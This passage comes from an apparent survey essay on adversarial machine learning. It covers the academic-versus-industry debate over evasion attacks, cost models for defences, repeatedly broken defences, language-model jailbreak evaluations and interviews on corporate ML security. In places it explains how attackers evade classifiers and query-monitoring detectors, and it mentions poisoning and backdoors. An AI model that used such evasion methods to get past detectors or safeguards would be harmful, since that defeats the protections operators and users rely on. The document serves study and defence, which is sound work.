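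Stein and colleagues preferred a classifier with a 2 percent false-positive rate today, when an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with a 1 percent rate tomorrow, when the attack affects 100,000. If those rates are applied to the affected users, the first classifier makes 20 mistakes and the second makes 1,000. They added that time spent refining a model against one attack could be better spent on other attacks.

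Their paper has little evidence of how well this worked. It plots one phishing attack, which Facebook detected in the eighth hour and then drove back. When Facebook had about 750 million users, outside researchers ran a network of automated fake accounts on it for about eight weeks. They infiltrated the site with a success rate of up to 80 percent and concluded that its defences were not effective enough. A system with many layers can still miss accounts that behave roughly like people. Facebook kept developing the approach, and *Deep Entity Classification* later described a further layer for abusive accounts that had evaded the others. This layer judged an account partly by its position in the network of connections between users.

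### What real attackers did to phishing pages

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues made the practitioners' case most fully in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). Some of them were academics, and others worked at Meta, the antivirus maker Norton and the AI security company Robust Intelligence. Many academic attacks calculate a gradient to find which small changes to an input would alter a model's score fastest. Apruzzese and colleagues used three case studies to argue that real attackers have easier methods.

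In the first, a spammer wants to post a pornographic image with a link on Facebook. One layer of defence checks whether a program is doing the posting, the next whether the account is fake or stolen, and a third whether the account behaves like an ordinary user's. Only the last layer examines the image and text, and it uses the kind of deep network that academics usually attack. A spammer whose post disappears doesn't know which layer caught it, and the same post may get a different response next time.

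Layering also works because a single spam post earns very little. A professional spammer therefore has to post a lot, which the earlier layers are good at detecting. Someone who posts rarely and carefully imitates a normal user may get past them, but would seldom earn enough to justify the effort, and Facebook can tolerate a few such spammers.

For the second case study, Apruzzese and colleagues looked for adversarial examples among real phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. A commercial detector had analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022 and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about half of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks, sometimes several on one page. On 25 pages they had changed the style of the company's name, on 23 they had blurred the logo, and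 on 20 they had cropped parts of the page. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't prove how the pages were made, but nothing suggested that the attackers had used gradients.

The sample is biased towards this conclusion because it includes only pages the detector was unsure about. A highly successful adversarial example would make the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have reached the analysts. The study is good evidence that crude methods are common, but much weaker evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

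The case study also doesn't show that attackers ignore the model. Blurring a logo so that an image classifier won't recognize it is evasion, just as adding innocent words to spam was. The case study therefore counts more against the academics' methods than against their warning.

The third case study was a 2021 contest to alter ten phishing pages so that they still looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector. The winners, two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, used 320 queries and finished on day 42, the last day. The third-placed contestant, working alone, used 608 queries but finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982, probably with an automated method that took little human effort.

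Academic papers often measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, and the winners' attack needed the fewest, though it may well have taken the most working time. The dates are only a rough guide to that time, because the winners had waited to see how others did, but the general point is convincing. A criminal cares about hours and money, and may be willing to send 10,000 queries if a program does the work and nobody blocks it. The contest is less reassuring about the detectors, since all four teams beat all seven of them.

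### Papers about pictures

Apruzzese and colleagues also examined all 88 papers on attacking or defending learning systems that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89 percent covered only deep networks and 63 percent included experiments on images. Only 5 percent dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection, the subjects that security companies mostly work on. A fifth included tests of a real system, and 27 percent did not mention costs.

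Apruzzese and colleagues made four recommendations, without calling the papers wrong. Threat models should cover the whole product, not just the model inside it. They should also include estimates of the costs to both attacker and defender, including people's time. Companies and academics should work together, for example through programs that reward outsiders for finding flaws. Researchers should publish their code and treat errors as something to learn from.

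The two sides had argued publicly that July. Joshua Saxe, chief scientist of the AI team at the security company Sophos, posted on Twitter that robustness to adversarial examples was not the team's first priority. He contrasted the single classifier that academics imagine with the many stages of a real malware detector. Battista Biggio replied that attacks on a model could still reveal blind spots in a complex product. Konstantin Berlin, who headed the Sophos team, pointed out that many more common attacks already got past detection and asked, "why prioritize this one?" He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale.

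Biggio answered that he and his colleagues had never tried to get past a complete antivirus product. They wanted to show that some designs, such as deep networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. Apruzzese and colleagues thought that both sides had a point but had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about attacks "at scale", while many academic papers assume a careful attacker with a few chosen targets. A product that blocks any popular attack within hours may still fail to protect a customer whom such an attacker targets.

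### When a defence is worth its cost

The practitioners' argument can be written as an inequality. A defence is worth building if

p × L × s > C

p is the chance of the attack in a given year, L the loss it would cause, s the share of that loss the defence would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the defence, including any extra mistakes it causes. The figures in the table are invented for illustration. They describe an online service choosing between a defence against attacks on its model and one against stolen accounts.

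| | Attack on the model | Stolen accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year (p) | 2% | 100% |
| Loss (L) | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Share prevented (s) | 50% | 20% |
| Expected saving (p × L × s) | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of defence (C) | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The service should spend its money on defending against stolen accounts. The defence against attacks on the model would prevent a larger share of the damage but lose $130,000 a year. It would pay for itself only if the chance of attack were above 15 percent. Even at 20 percent, when the expected saving would be $200,000, a service that could afford only one defence should still choose the one against stolen accounts.

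The academics mainly disputed p. Companies usually estimate it from past incidents, which were few. Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and got two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". But a company can count only the attacks it notices, and a successful evasion may look like an ordinary mistake. The chance of attack also changes with the defences. When cheap methods are blocked, criminals will try others, as Hotmail's spammers repeatedly did and as Wagner and Soto had predicted for anomaly detectors. A low p measured before a product is popular may therefore understate its later risk.

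The company that could build the defence may not be the one that suffers the loss (L). Apruzzese and colleagues imagined a customer who pays a ransom after malware gets past a purchased detector. The customer loses the money, while the seller's contract or insurance usually protects the seller. It may then be rational for the seller to leave out the defence, even if that is worse for the two of them combined. Digital Persona's view that customers should demand better fingerprint readers has the same problem.

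The practitioners have a stronger case on s, the share of the loss a defence prevents, because many published defences soon failed. If a defence prevents only 5 percent of the loss in the example, it saves at most $100,000 a year even if an attack is certain, which is less than the defence costs. A company could therefore accept everything the academics said about the danger and still reasonably decline to buy their defences.

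### Designing before the attacker arrives

Biggio and Roli replied for the academics by contrasting two approaches to security. In the reactive approach, a designer waits for an attack, studies it and adds a countermeasure. They objected that this cannot prevent an attack nobody has seen before. In the proactive approach, which they recommended, the designer works out before releasing the product what an attacker might do, simulates it, and adds countermeasures where they seem necessary. Apruzzese and colleagues accepted this procedure but wanted it to include costs, since an attack that would do great harm may still be too unlikely to justify a defence.

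Biggio and Roli's example of an arms race was image spam, in which the spammer puts the message in a picture so that a text filter won't detect it. They wrote that it began in 2005 and was sent in large volumes in 2006 and 2007. Companies responded by recognizing known images and extracting text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and researchers trained classifiers on the images' visual properties. Image spam later declined.

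Graham had considered image spam in December 2002 and thought it easy to stop. The images he had seen were stored on the web, and the code that linked to them was a strong sign of spam. Spammers later put the pictures inside the messages and surrounded them with innocent text. The reactive approach eventually coped, but only after a good deal of spam had got through. The proactive approach would not necessarily have done better, because Graham had considered the problem in advance and his answer held only until spammers changed their method.

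Thinking ahead is most valuable when it changes a decision that is easy to make early and hard to reverse. For example, a designer can decide at the start to hide a classifier's exact scores from attackers, or to prevent anonymous users from labeling the training data. Such choices may cost far less than making a finished model robust, so C may be lower for a company that acts early.

The cost of waiting also depends on how quickly a company can respond:

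expected loss from waiting = p × loss per day × days until the response works

Suppose the chance of an attack is 20 percent, and an attack would cost $5,000 a day until it is fixed. A service that can respond within a day can expect to lose $1,000 by waiting. If a manufacturer needs a year to replace devices its customers already own, it and those customers can together expect to lose $365,000. If a defence costs $150,000 in advance, the manufacturer should buy it and the service should wait, even if they agree about the danger.

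Facebook and Google had good reason to rely on reacting to attacks, because they ran their own systems, watched them constantly and could change them within hours or minutes. A similar argument applied to Sophos, as long as its analysts noticed an attack and its customers received the update. The argument is much weaker for a company that buys and deploys a model without anyone watching for attacks, because it may never learn that one happened. Interviews with developers later suggested that many had never thought about securing their models.

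## Researchers who doubted the research

Some academics shared the practitioners' doubts, but for different reasons. Intrusion detection specialists argued that attacks on learning systems were not the main worry because the systems failed too often in ordinary use. After 2014, researchers who had attacked image classifiers began to ask whether their own experiments resembled anything a criminal would do, and why so few of the proposed defences worked.

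### Nine assumptions about anomalies

*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) traced anomaly detection to a 1987 paper by Dorothy Denning, who proposed that break-ins would show up as abnormal use of a computer. Carrie Gates, of the software company CA's research laboratory, and Carol Taylor, of the University of Idaho, argued that researchers had extended Denning's idea from single computers to whole networks without checking that it still held. They listed nine assumptions behind this work.

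Three of these concern the problem itself: that attacks look anomalous, that they are rare, and that anomalies are malicious. On one arbitrarily chosen day at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, 138 outside machines each scanned at least 25,000 of the laboratory's addresses. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than twice the number of incoming connections that succeeded. If scanning counts as an attack, attacks were not rare that day. Many anomalies were harmless. In a 1990 study of one computer science department's network, the causes of anomalies included a malfunctioning machine, a new protocol and a graduate student's project.

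Another three assumptions concern training data: that researchers can get data free of attacks, that simulated data resemble real data, and that traffic stays much the same. Live traffic is full of scans and worms, and a detector trained on it will learn to accept them. The effect is the same as poisoning, even if nobody intends it. Many researchers avoided the problem by using a simulated collection that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory made in 1998 and 1999, but its traffic was less varied than real traffic and contained no harmless anomalies.

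The remaining three assumptions concern daily use. Researchers assumed that a false alarm rate above 1 percent was acceptable, that every organization meant the same thing by "malicious", and that administrators had time to investigate unexplained anomalies. One paper described a false alarm rate of "only 4.6%". Suppose a network has a million connections a day, of which 100 are break-ins. A detector that catches all 100 but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest produces about 10,000 false alarms a day, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real.

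Evasion is a small part of this argument. Gates and Taylor mention it when discussing the assumption that attacks look anomalous, citing Tan and colleagues' work on blind spots. They thought the method already worked poorly against intruders who didn't disguise their break-ins, and the possibility that some could was one more reason to doubt it.

### Outside the closed world

Four years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why machine learning was still so rare in working intrusion detectors. Both were at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley and had long worked on Bro, a network monitor that large sites used daily. Their paper *Outside the Closed World* (2010) observed that operators relied almost entirely on systems that look for known attacks. The anomaly detectors that had found customers mostly tracked simple statistics of heavily aggregated traffic. Meanwhile,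 machine learning was working well for recommending products, reading printed text and filtering spam.

Sommer and Paxson thought that detecting intrusions was fundamentally different from other uses of machine learning. Learning algorithms are good at recognizing things similar to what they have seen. A spam filter has many examples of both kinds of mail, but an anomaly detector has only examples of normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspect. That makes sense only in a "closed world", where the examples cover all normal behaviour.

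Errors also matter more. A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed break-in can do serious damage. Even a correct alarm may be of little use if it reports only that some traffic is unusual, because the analyst still has to find out what the traffic means. Network traffic also varies so much that it is hard to find a stable definition of normal, and researchers had little realistic data to test on.

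They discussed evasion near the end of this list, as one of the difficulties of evaluating a detector. Exploiting the details of a learning algorithm, they argued, takes considerable effort and skill, whereas most attackers look for any vulnerable machine. They therefore considered the risk small in many environments and thought researchers should solve the other problems first. They made an exception for sites that expect determined attackers.

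This ranking resembles the practitioners' argument about easier attacks, but it came from people explaining why a technology had failed to spread. If hardly anyone used learning to detect intrusions, Wagner and Soto's warning applied to very few people. The same is true of the attacks on programs that learned worm signatures. Low use probably explains most of industry's silence about these two lines of research.

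Low use of machine learning doesn't explain industry's response to the research on spam. Learning filters were already popular when Dalvi's group and Lowd and Meek published, and Hotmail was among the services that used them. Companies protected these filters mainly by retraining them and adding other layers of defense. Fingerprint readers were also on sale when Matsumoto tested them. Low use explains much less about the later 2010s, when companies were putting deep networks into many kinds of products, than it might about 2006.

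A warning about an unused technology can still be valuable, because designers can act on it before customers depend on the product. But Gates and Taylor, like Sommer and Paxson, gave designers of intrusion detectors good reason to work on false alarms first, because even a detector that is hard to evade protects nobody if false alarms lead administrators to switch it off.

### What an attacker may change

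By 2018 most research on evasion dealt with pictures. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found well over fifty papers on defences that used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture x with the correct label y and adds a change δ, looking for

δ* = argmax L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

L is the loss, so the attacker wants the change that makes the classifier as wrong as possible. ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, often measured as the largest change to any single pixel, and the limit ε is supposed to keep the change hard to see. But ‖δ‖ is a poor measure of what people notice, because moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel counts as a large change even though it hardly alters the picture's appearance.

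Four of the five researchers worked at Google, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped establish these rules. They sorted attackers into five classes by what an attacker may submit, and looked for a realistic threat in each.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that preserves its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
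| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Gilmer and colleagues accepted that a subtle change can help an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery. But they could not find a product or service where an attacker would have to make the change undetectable, although more than fifty papers had proposed defenses against roughly that kind of attacker. Viewers of an illegal boxing stream, for example, will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. A spammer doesn't start from a random message and has no reason to keep the changes small.

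They explicitly exempted from their criticism some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion, which had started from real attackers. Lowd and Meek's spammer, who may add any words as long as the message still sells the product, belongs in the fourth row of the table. The objection that nobody needs imperceptible changes applies to research published after 2004, so it would not have justified a company in dismissing that year's warnings.

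### Knocking over the stop sign

Papers on defences often mentioned a stop sign that an attacker alters slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could knock the sign over or cover it with a bag. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow signs down.

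Other popular examples had similar problems. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but a person may review the photograph, so a spray that makes the plate unreadable to both would work better. Patterned glasses might get an intruder past a face-recognition system at a checkpoint, but a good mask would fool the guard as well as the system.

In the simplest attack in the paper, which Gilmer and colleagues called the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs and hopes that the classifier gets one wrong. Their example was Not Hotdog, a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. People on Twitter had fooled it with a granola bar and a traffic cone. Many defences made this attack easier, because they lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures.

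Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about how much this matters. In a separate passage of the paper, he argued that the number of errors is usually less important for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. An attacker with a reliable method does not need errors to be common. He recommended choosing between accuracy and robustness by estimating how often an attacker will be present.

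In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) give figures that allow such an estimate. They trained one image classifier normally and another by adversarial training, in which the training data includes images altered to fool the classifier.

| Training | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under a white-box attack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 93.1% | 2.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.6% | 51.6% |

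If q is the share of inputs that are attacks of this kind, the hardened classifier makes fewer errors overall only when

49.3q > 10.5(1 − q)

which means that q must be above about 17.5 percent. An ordinary company that expected one attack in a thousand inputs would lose a great deal of accuracy for very little protection. The calculation counts all errors as equally bad, however. If one successful attack does as much harm as a thousand ordinary mistakes, the hardened classifier becomes the better choice at a far lower q.

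### A test bed for a general weakness

Researchers who studied small changes had a good answer to the objection that criminals don't need them. Gilmer and colleagues themselves reported that Goodfellow and his earlier co-authors had intended small changes as a toy problem. Such changes are convenient because they almost never alter what a picture shows, so a computer can keep the original label and check the classifier's answer automatically. Researchers hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

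*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a testing guide, lists protection against attackers as only one of three common reasons to study defences. Another is to measure progress in machine learning, because tiny changes to the input can reduce a classifier that outperforms people to random guessing, which suggests that it decides in a fundamentally different way than people do. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini, who has broken many published defences, used the example of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" after an invisible change to the image. He said that nobody gains anything by this, but that it points to something fundamental about all such models.

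An attacker who may make any change that preserves the content may also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes will fail against this attacker too. Resisting tiny changes proves much less, because the attacker can also make larger ones. Gilmer and colleagues tested a classifier of handwritten digits that was the best available under the standard rules and that nobody had managed to break. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit clearly readable, the classifier resisted none of the attacks. Drawing a straight line across the picture at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six attempts.

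The test bed had revealed the general weakness but had not produced a general fix. Goodfellow added in a footnote that basic research on small changes might still help security later. That is a reasonable argument for funding the research, but the knocked-over stop sign is more relevant to a company deciding what to protect this year.

### Ten years of broken defences

Progress on the toy problem was also slow. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defences that others later showed to be much weaker than their inventors had reported. By August 2019, researchers had published several hundred papers proposing defences, and Carlini (2019) reported in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* that most of the defences were soon broken.

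Carlini (2022), in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, compared this record with that of cryptography, which had arrived at AES, a cipher he called "basically perfect", in less than six years. Researchers in his field were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break. On one slide he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?", and he called for more attacks and defences on practical systems. He also credited the field with learning to test defences properly, and said certified robustness had advanced further than he expected. A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee that no input change below a given size will alter the model's output.

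In a gloomier later talk, he said that more than nine thousand papers in ten years had brought "very limited progress" on one small problem, and that accuracy under attack on a standard set of pictures had levelled off after 2020. He also demonstrated an attack on a defence from a leading security conference. He changed one character in the test code, which reversed the direction of the attack and cut the classifier's accuracy from 92 percent to about 5 percent. He warned his audience, who worked on making AI systems behave as intended, that they could have "nothing to show for it" in ten years if they repeated his field's mistakes. In 2025, Biggio also saw only small progress after more than 20 years.

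Eykholt and colleagues, at IBM and Stony Brook University, blamed the way researchers judge each other's work. Kevin Eykholt had helped make altered stop signs that fooled image classifiers. He and his co-authors counted 21 papers on evasion attacks at two major security conferences in 2023, and only four on defences. Reviewers expected a defence to withstand every possible attack, but accepted attacks that depended on unlikely circumstances.

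One of the 21 described a hospital employee who opens a patient's records without permission and hides this from a system that looks for unusual access. The employee knows everything about the detection model and at least 30 percent of the week's record requests, or about 25,000. Eykholt and colleagues estimated that a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, seven days a week, would observe 140 requests. Someone on the hospital's technical staff might know the rest, but could probably bypass the detector.

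They also showed that researchers who test a model in isolation miss the protection that monitoring can add. An attacker searching for a change that fools the model usually sends many nearly identical pictures, much as someone guessing a password makes many failed attempts. Without monitoring, a white-box and a black-box attack each succeeded in all 100 trials against the hardened classifier. When a detector compared each picture with the last 50 and raised an alarm at close matches, the attacks succeeded in 7 and 13 trials, respectively. The detector raised no false alarms in a separate test on more than 130,000 ordinary pictures and voice commands.

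An attacker who sent enough harmless pictures between the suspicious ones nearly always succeeded despite the monitoring. An attacker with a copy of the model, or a good imitation of it, could do the whole search without sending the company anything. Monitoring still makes some attacks slower and more expensive, which may be enough against the criminals Apruzzese and colleagues described.

### Harder to measure

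Researchers have since turned to language models, which are difficult even to test fairly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued that the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their main example is the jailbreak, a text that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. A wrong label on a picture of a cat is easy to recognize, but no formula defines a harmful answer, so researchers often use another language model to judge. That model may count any answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, or be manipulated by an attack itself.

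The attacker's search is also less orderly with text than with images. A pixel can change by a small amount, so a gradient shows which way to change it, but a word can only be replaced by another word. Rando and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people still found better jailbreaks than automatic methods did, so a defence that survives an automatic attack may fail against a patient person. Companies also update their models without announcing it, which makes experiments hard to repeat. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) concluded that tests of language-model defences against attackers who adapt to the defence were worse than the field's tests had been a decade earlier.

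Results from 2026 are more mixed. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that campaigns of 50,000 attempts to disguise the wording of forbidden requests succeeded at most 0.2 percent of the time, which is real progress against one class of attack. Attacks that presented the request in a misleading context still worked, more often for some kinds of harm than for others. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven smaller models and found that their ranking depended on how success was measured, so a buyer may not be able to tell which model is most robust.

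### What to do without a cure

A company could reasonably ask how to act on a warning that came with no working defence. The early papers offered little help with this, and most later defences tried to repair the model itself, which nobody knew how to do.

But a company also decides how much to rely on a model. Gilmer and colleagues noted that a voice assistant can notify its owner whenever it receives a command, which would reveal hidden commands. Apple's face recognition uses a depth map as well as a picture, which stops some fakes without making the picture classifier any more robust. An online service can limit how many queries each account sends. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) recommends adapting ordinary security practice in this way, on the grounds that security engineers already deal with large, unpredictable programs that they can't fully understand.

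Measures such as human review have been available for as long as the warnings. A bank that learned in 2006 that nobody could make a fraud classifier reliable against a determined opponent could have kept a person in charge of large payments. It could have done this without a better classifier, as long as it knew that high test accuracy did not guarantee reliability against someone trying to fool the system. So although the lack of effective defences is a good reason not to buy any, it is a poor reason to ignore the research.

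It is stronger for a company that has already sold a device it can neither monitor nor update. Even then, the company could tell customers what the device should not be used to protect. Companies still lack a way to decide how much protection is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that testers regularly fail to find a model's weaknesses before its release, and calls for clearer guidance on how evidence of robustness should affect the decision to accept a risk or add other safeguards.

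## The organisational explanation: no knowledge, no owner, no tools

Engineers at Facebook, Google and Sophos knew about attacks on learning systems and chose to work on other problems first. Many companies may never have made such a choice. Around 2019, researchers began asking people who build learning systems how they protected them. Most did very little, and often they had not considered the danger at all. They had never studied the subject, nobody was responsible for the security of these systems, and they knew of no tools that would help.

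### Microsoft's interviews with 28 organizations

*Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews that Microsoft employees conducted with 28 organizations. At each one, they interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as cybersecurity, healthcare, finance and government. All had fairly mature machine learning projects, so they should have been among the best prepared organizations outside the big online services.

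All 28 organisations said the security of their AI systems mattered to their business. But only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. One security analyst named targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and said attacks on learning systems looked "futuristic".

Kumar and colleagues say in their introduction that 25 of 28 organizations (89 percent) lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. In their results, the figure is 22 of 25 (88 percent), because three government bodies did not give a usable answer. The larger figure may count those three as unprepared.

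They also asked each organization to choose the one attack that would affect it most.

| Attack | Organizations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Copying a model by sending it queries | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from a model's answers | 4 |
| Hiding a backdoor in a model, so that a secret signal makes it misbehave | 4 |
| Finding out whether a particular record was in the training data | 3 |
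| Adversarial examples | 2 |
| Five other attacks, including altered physical objects | 0 |

The answers add up to 29, one too many, so at least one figure must be slightly wrong. Adversarial examples, the subject of most of the academic papers, still came close to last. Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning came first because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had corrupted in 2016. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about inappropriate recommendations to customers. A bank worried about client and employee data, and a retailer worried about competitors copying its algorithm. Most research on image classifiers would have been of little use to a company with these worries.

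### Five later studies

The later studies questioned individuals. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) reports an online survey that ran from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who followed the link, 94 completed the questionnaire, and 83 remained after the researchers removed students. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people from at least 26 countries.

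Two groups held longer interviews. For *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues spoke to 15 people at European companies with fewer than 200 employees and asked them to draw their systems and mark where someone might attack. Two multinationals, each with more than 140,000 employees, had declined to take part after internal risk assessments. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for about 80 minutes each, recruiting them through Upwork, a website for freelancers.

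The most recent and smallest study is *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), in which Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity, and tested teaching exercises on 15 students. They describe Boenisch and colleagues' work as interviews with 72 people, but the original paper reports a questionnaire with 83.

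Each of the larger studies measured knowledge differently.

| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organizations | 5 had a working knowledge of the subject |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 people | 24% had heard of none of four attacks |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people | 5 did not mention the subject until asked |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 people | 29% said they knew the subject |
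| Mink and colleagues | 21 people | nearly half did not know of it |

The two surveys probably overstate how much people knew. Boenisch and colleagues told people in advance that the survey was about security and privacy. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in an online group for users of a toolkit that tests models against attacks. Nine people they approached declined because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant. Mink and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving security out of their job offer to freelancers, who may differ from permanent staff.

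### Learning by accident

In Boenisch and colleagues' survey, only 30 percent of respondents had learned something about the security or privacy of machine learning at university, while about 70 percent had picked it up through practice or on their own. The researchers combined respondents' familiarity with various attacks and defences into an awareness score. The score did not depend measurably on a person's degree or the size of their company, but it rose moderately with years of experience in machine learning. Nearly two thirds said securing their models was important or very important, yet they scored no higher than the rest.

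Mink and colleagues' interviews help to explain this. Machine learning changes so fast that practitioners mainly learn what a project, an employer or a degree requires, and that rarely included attacks on models. Employers provided security training, but it covered passwords, access to data and phishing emails. Several interviewees had heard about attacks on models only from podcasts, blogs or social media, which seldom explained how to deal with them.

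The academic warnings were public, but most of the people building the systems would have struggled to use the papers even if they found them. One participant, at a defence agency, guessed that one practitioner in ten could read them. Another complained that papers start at a high level without explaining where a method is used or why. Others had trouble reproducing published results.

Kakkad and colleagues found that professionals with a background in security worried more about attacks on models, while a background in machine learning made no clear difference. This fits the other studies, but a sample of 12 people is too small to establish it. Ten of the 12 had worked with machine learning, which left only two for comparison.

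Their exercises for students had more encouraging results. In one, the student poisons a bakery's chatbot until it misreads an order for one kind of cookie as an order for something else. After the exercises, more students than before rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. But most of the students already specialized in information security, and Kakkad and colleagues did not test whether the lesson lasted.

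### Whose job is it?

Many learning systems pass through several teams, and an attack can begin in one team's work and do its damage in another's. Mink and colleagues give the example of poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with data during collection but the harm appears only once the trained model is in use. One data scientist they interviewed trained models on data from clients and did not know whether the data engineers had run any security checks. A data engineer at another company knew little about the models that would use the data.

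Suppose the first team checks that customer feedback arrives complete and in the right format. The second team trains a model on most of the feedback and tests it on the rest. If an attacker has planted false feedback throughout, the model may still pass because the test data contain the same kind of false feedback. Both teams followed their procedures, but neither was looking for an attacker.

Security departments often did not take responsibility for protecting machine learning systems. A data science manager in banking told Mink and colleagues that the information security team had never worked on a project with the data scientists. Other participants assigned responsibility to web developers, the IT department or the company's owner. In Bieringer and colleagues' interviews, 4 of 15 people passed responsibility to someone else, such as a client or another team.

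Boenisch and colleagues' results are less bleak. Most of their respondents said that somebody looked after the security of their models, although some companies of every size had nobody doing so. But the person responsible may have little idea what to look for. In Mink and colleagues' study, only one participant had tested a model for weaknesses to attack before releasing it, and none monitored a model for attacks afterwards. One data scientist promised colleagues a treat if they could break a new model, but the colleagues were looking for inputs that caused errors by accident rather than for ways to attack it.

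Companies sometimes had protection without intending it. Three of Bieringer and colleagues' participants had people checking a model's work for reasons unrelated to security, and others retrained their models to improve accuracy. Both can make an attack harder. Mink and colleagues found that only one of their participants had a defence in place, but the systems may have been less exposed than this suggests, though a company can easily drop a safeguard it doesn't know it has.

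### Leaving it to the supplier

Of the 28 organizations in Kumar and colleagues' study, only 2 built their learning systems from scratch, 16 used toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, and 10 rented machine learning as an online service. Many security analysts assumed that the algorithms in the toolkits were already secure and had been tested against attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this assumption came from ordinary software, where people expect Google or Facebook to test a library's security before releasing it. A customer of one online service likewise expected the provider to supply robust algorithms.

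Boenisch and colleagues found the same attitude. One respondent, who relied on Google's and Amazon's cloud services to train models and store data, wrote, "I hope their default security support is enough".

This division of work is reasonable for many ordinary flaws. If a toolkit contains a programming error, its maker can correct it for everyone. But the maker does not choose the customer's data, so a company could train the toy spam filter with a flawless toolkit and still get a filter that treats the word "campus" as a sign of legitimate mail. The customer may also expose the model to the public in ways the maker never sees. So the supplier can reasonably assume that the customer is handling the problem, while the customer assumes that the supplier is.

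Tools for testing models existed by 2020. Boenisch and colleagues asked about eight security and privacy libraries, including CleverHans and Foolbox, which generate attacks. Very few respondents had used any of them. Only one library, a privacy library from the makers of TensorFlow, was familiar to about half of the respondents. None of Mink and colleagues' participants knew of a ready-made defence. Several said they would look for one in the Python packages or cloud services they already used.

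Mink and colleagues recommend putting defences into popular toolkits, which would reach people who never read a paper. This would help less with attacks that have no good defence. But a company without a defence can still test its models, because testing requires only an attack, and researchers had published many.

### Customers and the law

Clients and managers rarely asked for protection against attacks on models because, according to Mink and colleagues' participants, they didn't know about such attacks or didn't worry about them. One participant had taken courses in data privacy to satisfy big clients, which suggests that demand changes behaviour. But Mink and colleagues knew of no commercial certificate in adversarial machine learning that a client could have asked for. Vance Bjorn had said in 2002 that customers should drive the need for better fingerprint readers, but twenty years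 later, customers who hadn't heard of attacks on models couldn't ask for protection against them.

The participant who worked in defence was the exception. Their team regularly faced opponents who tried to deceive its models, so it planned for them. Even there, clients seldom asked for protection, and the team had to convince its data suppliers that such attacks were real. The participant estimated that defending the models properly would take three or four very expensive specialists and cost millions of dollars a year.

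One engineer said that project schedules were too short to leave time or energy for security. Some defences also reduce accuracy, and an analyst who made financial forecasts thought the security staff should adapt to the model.

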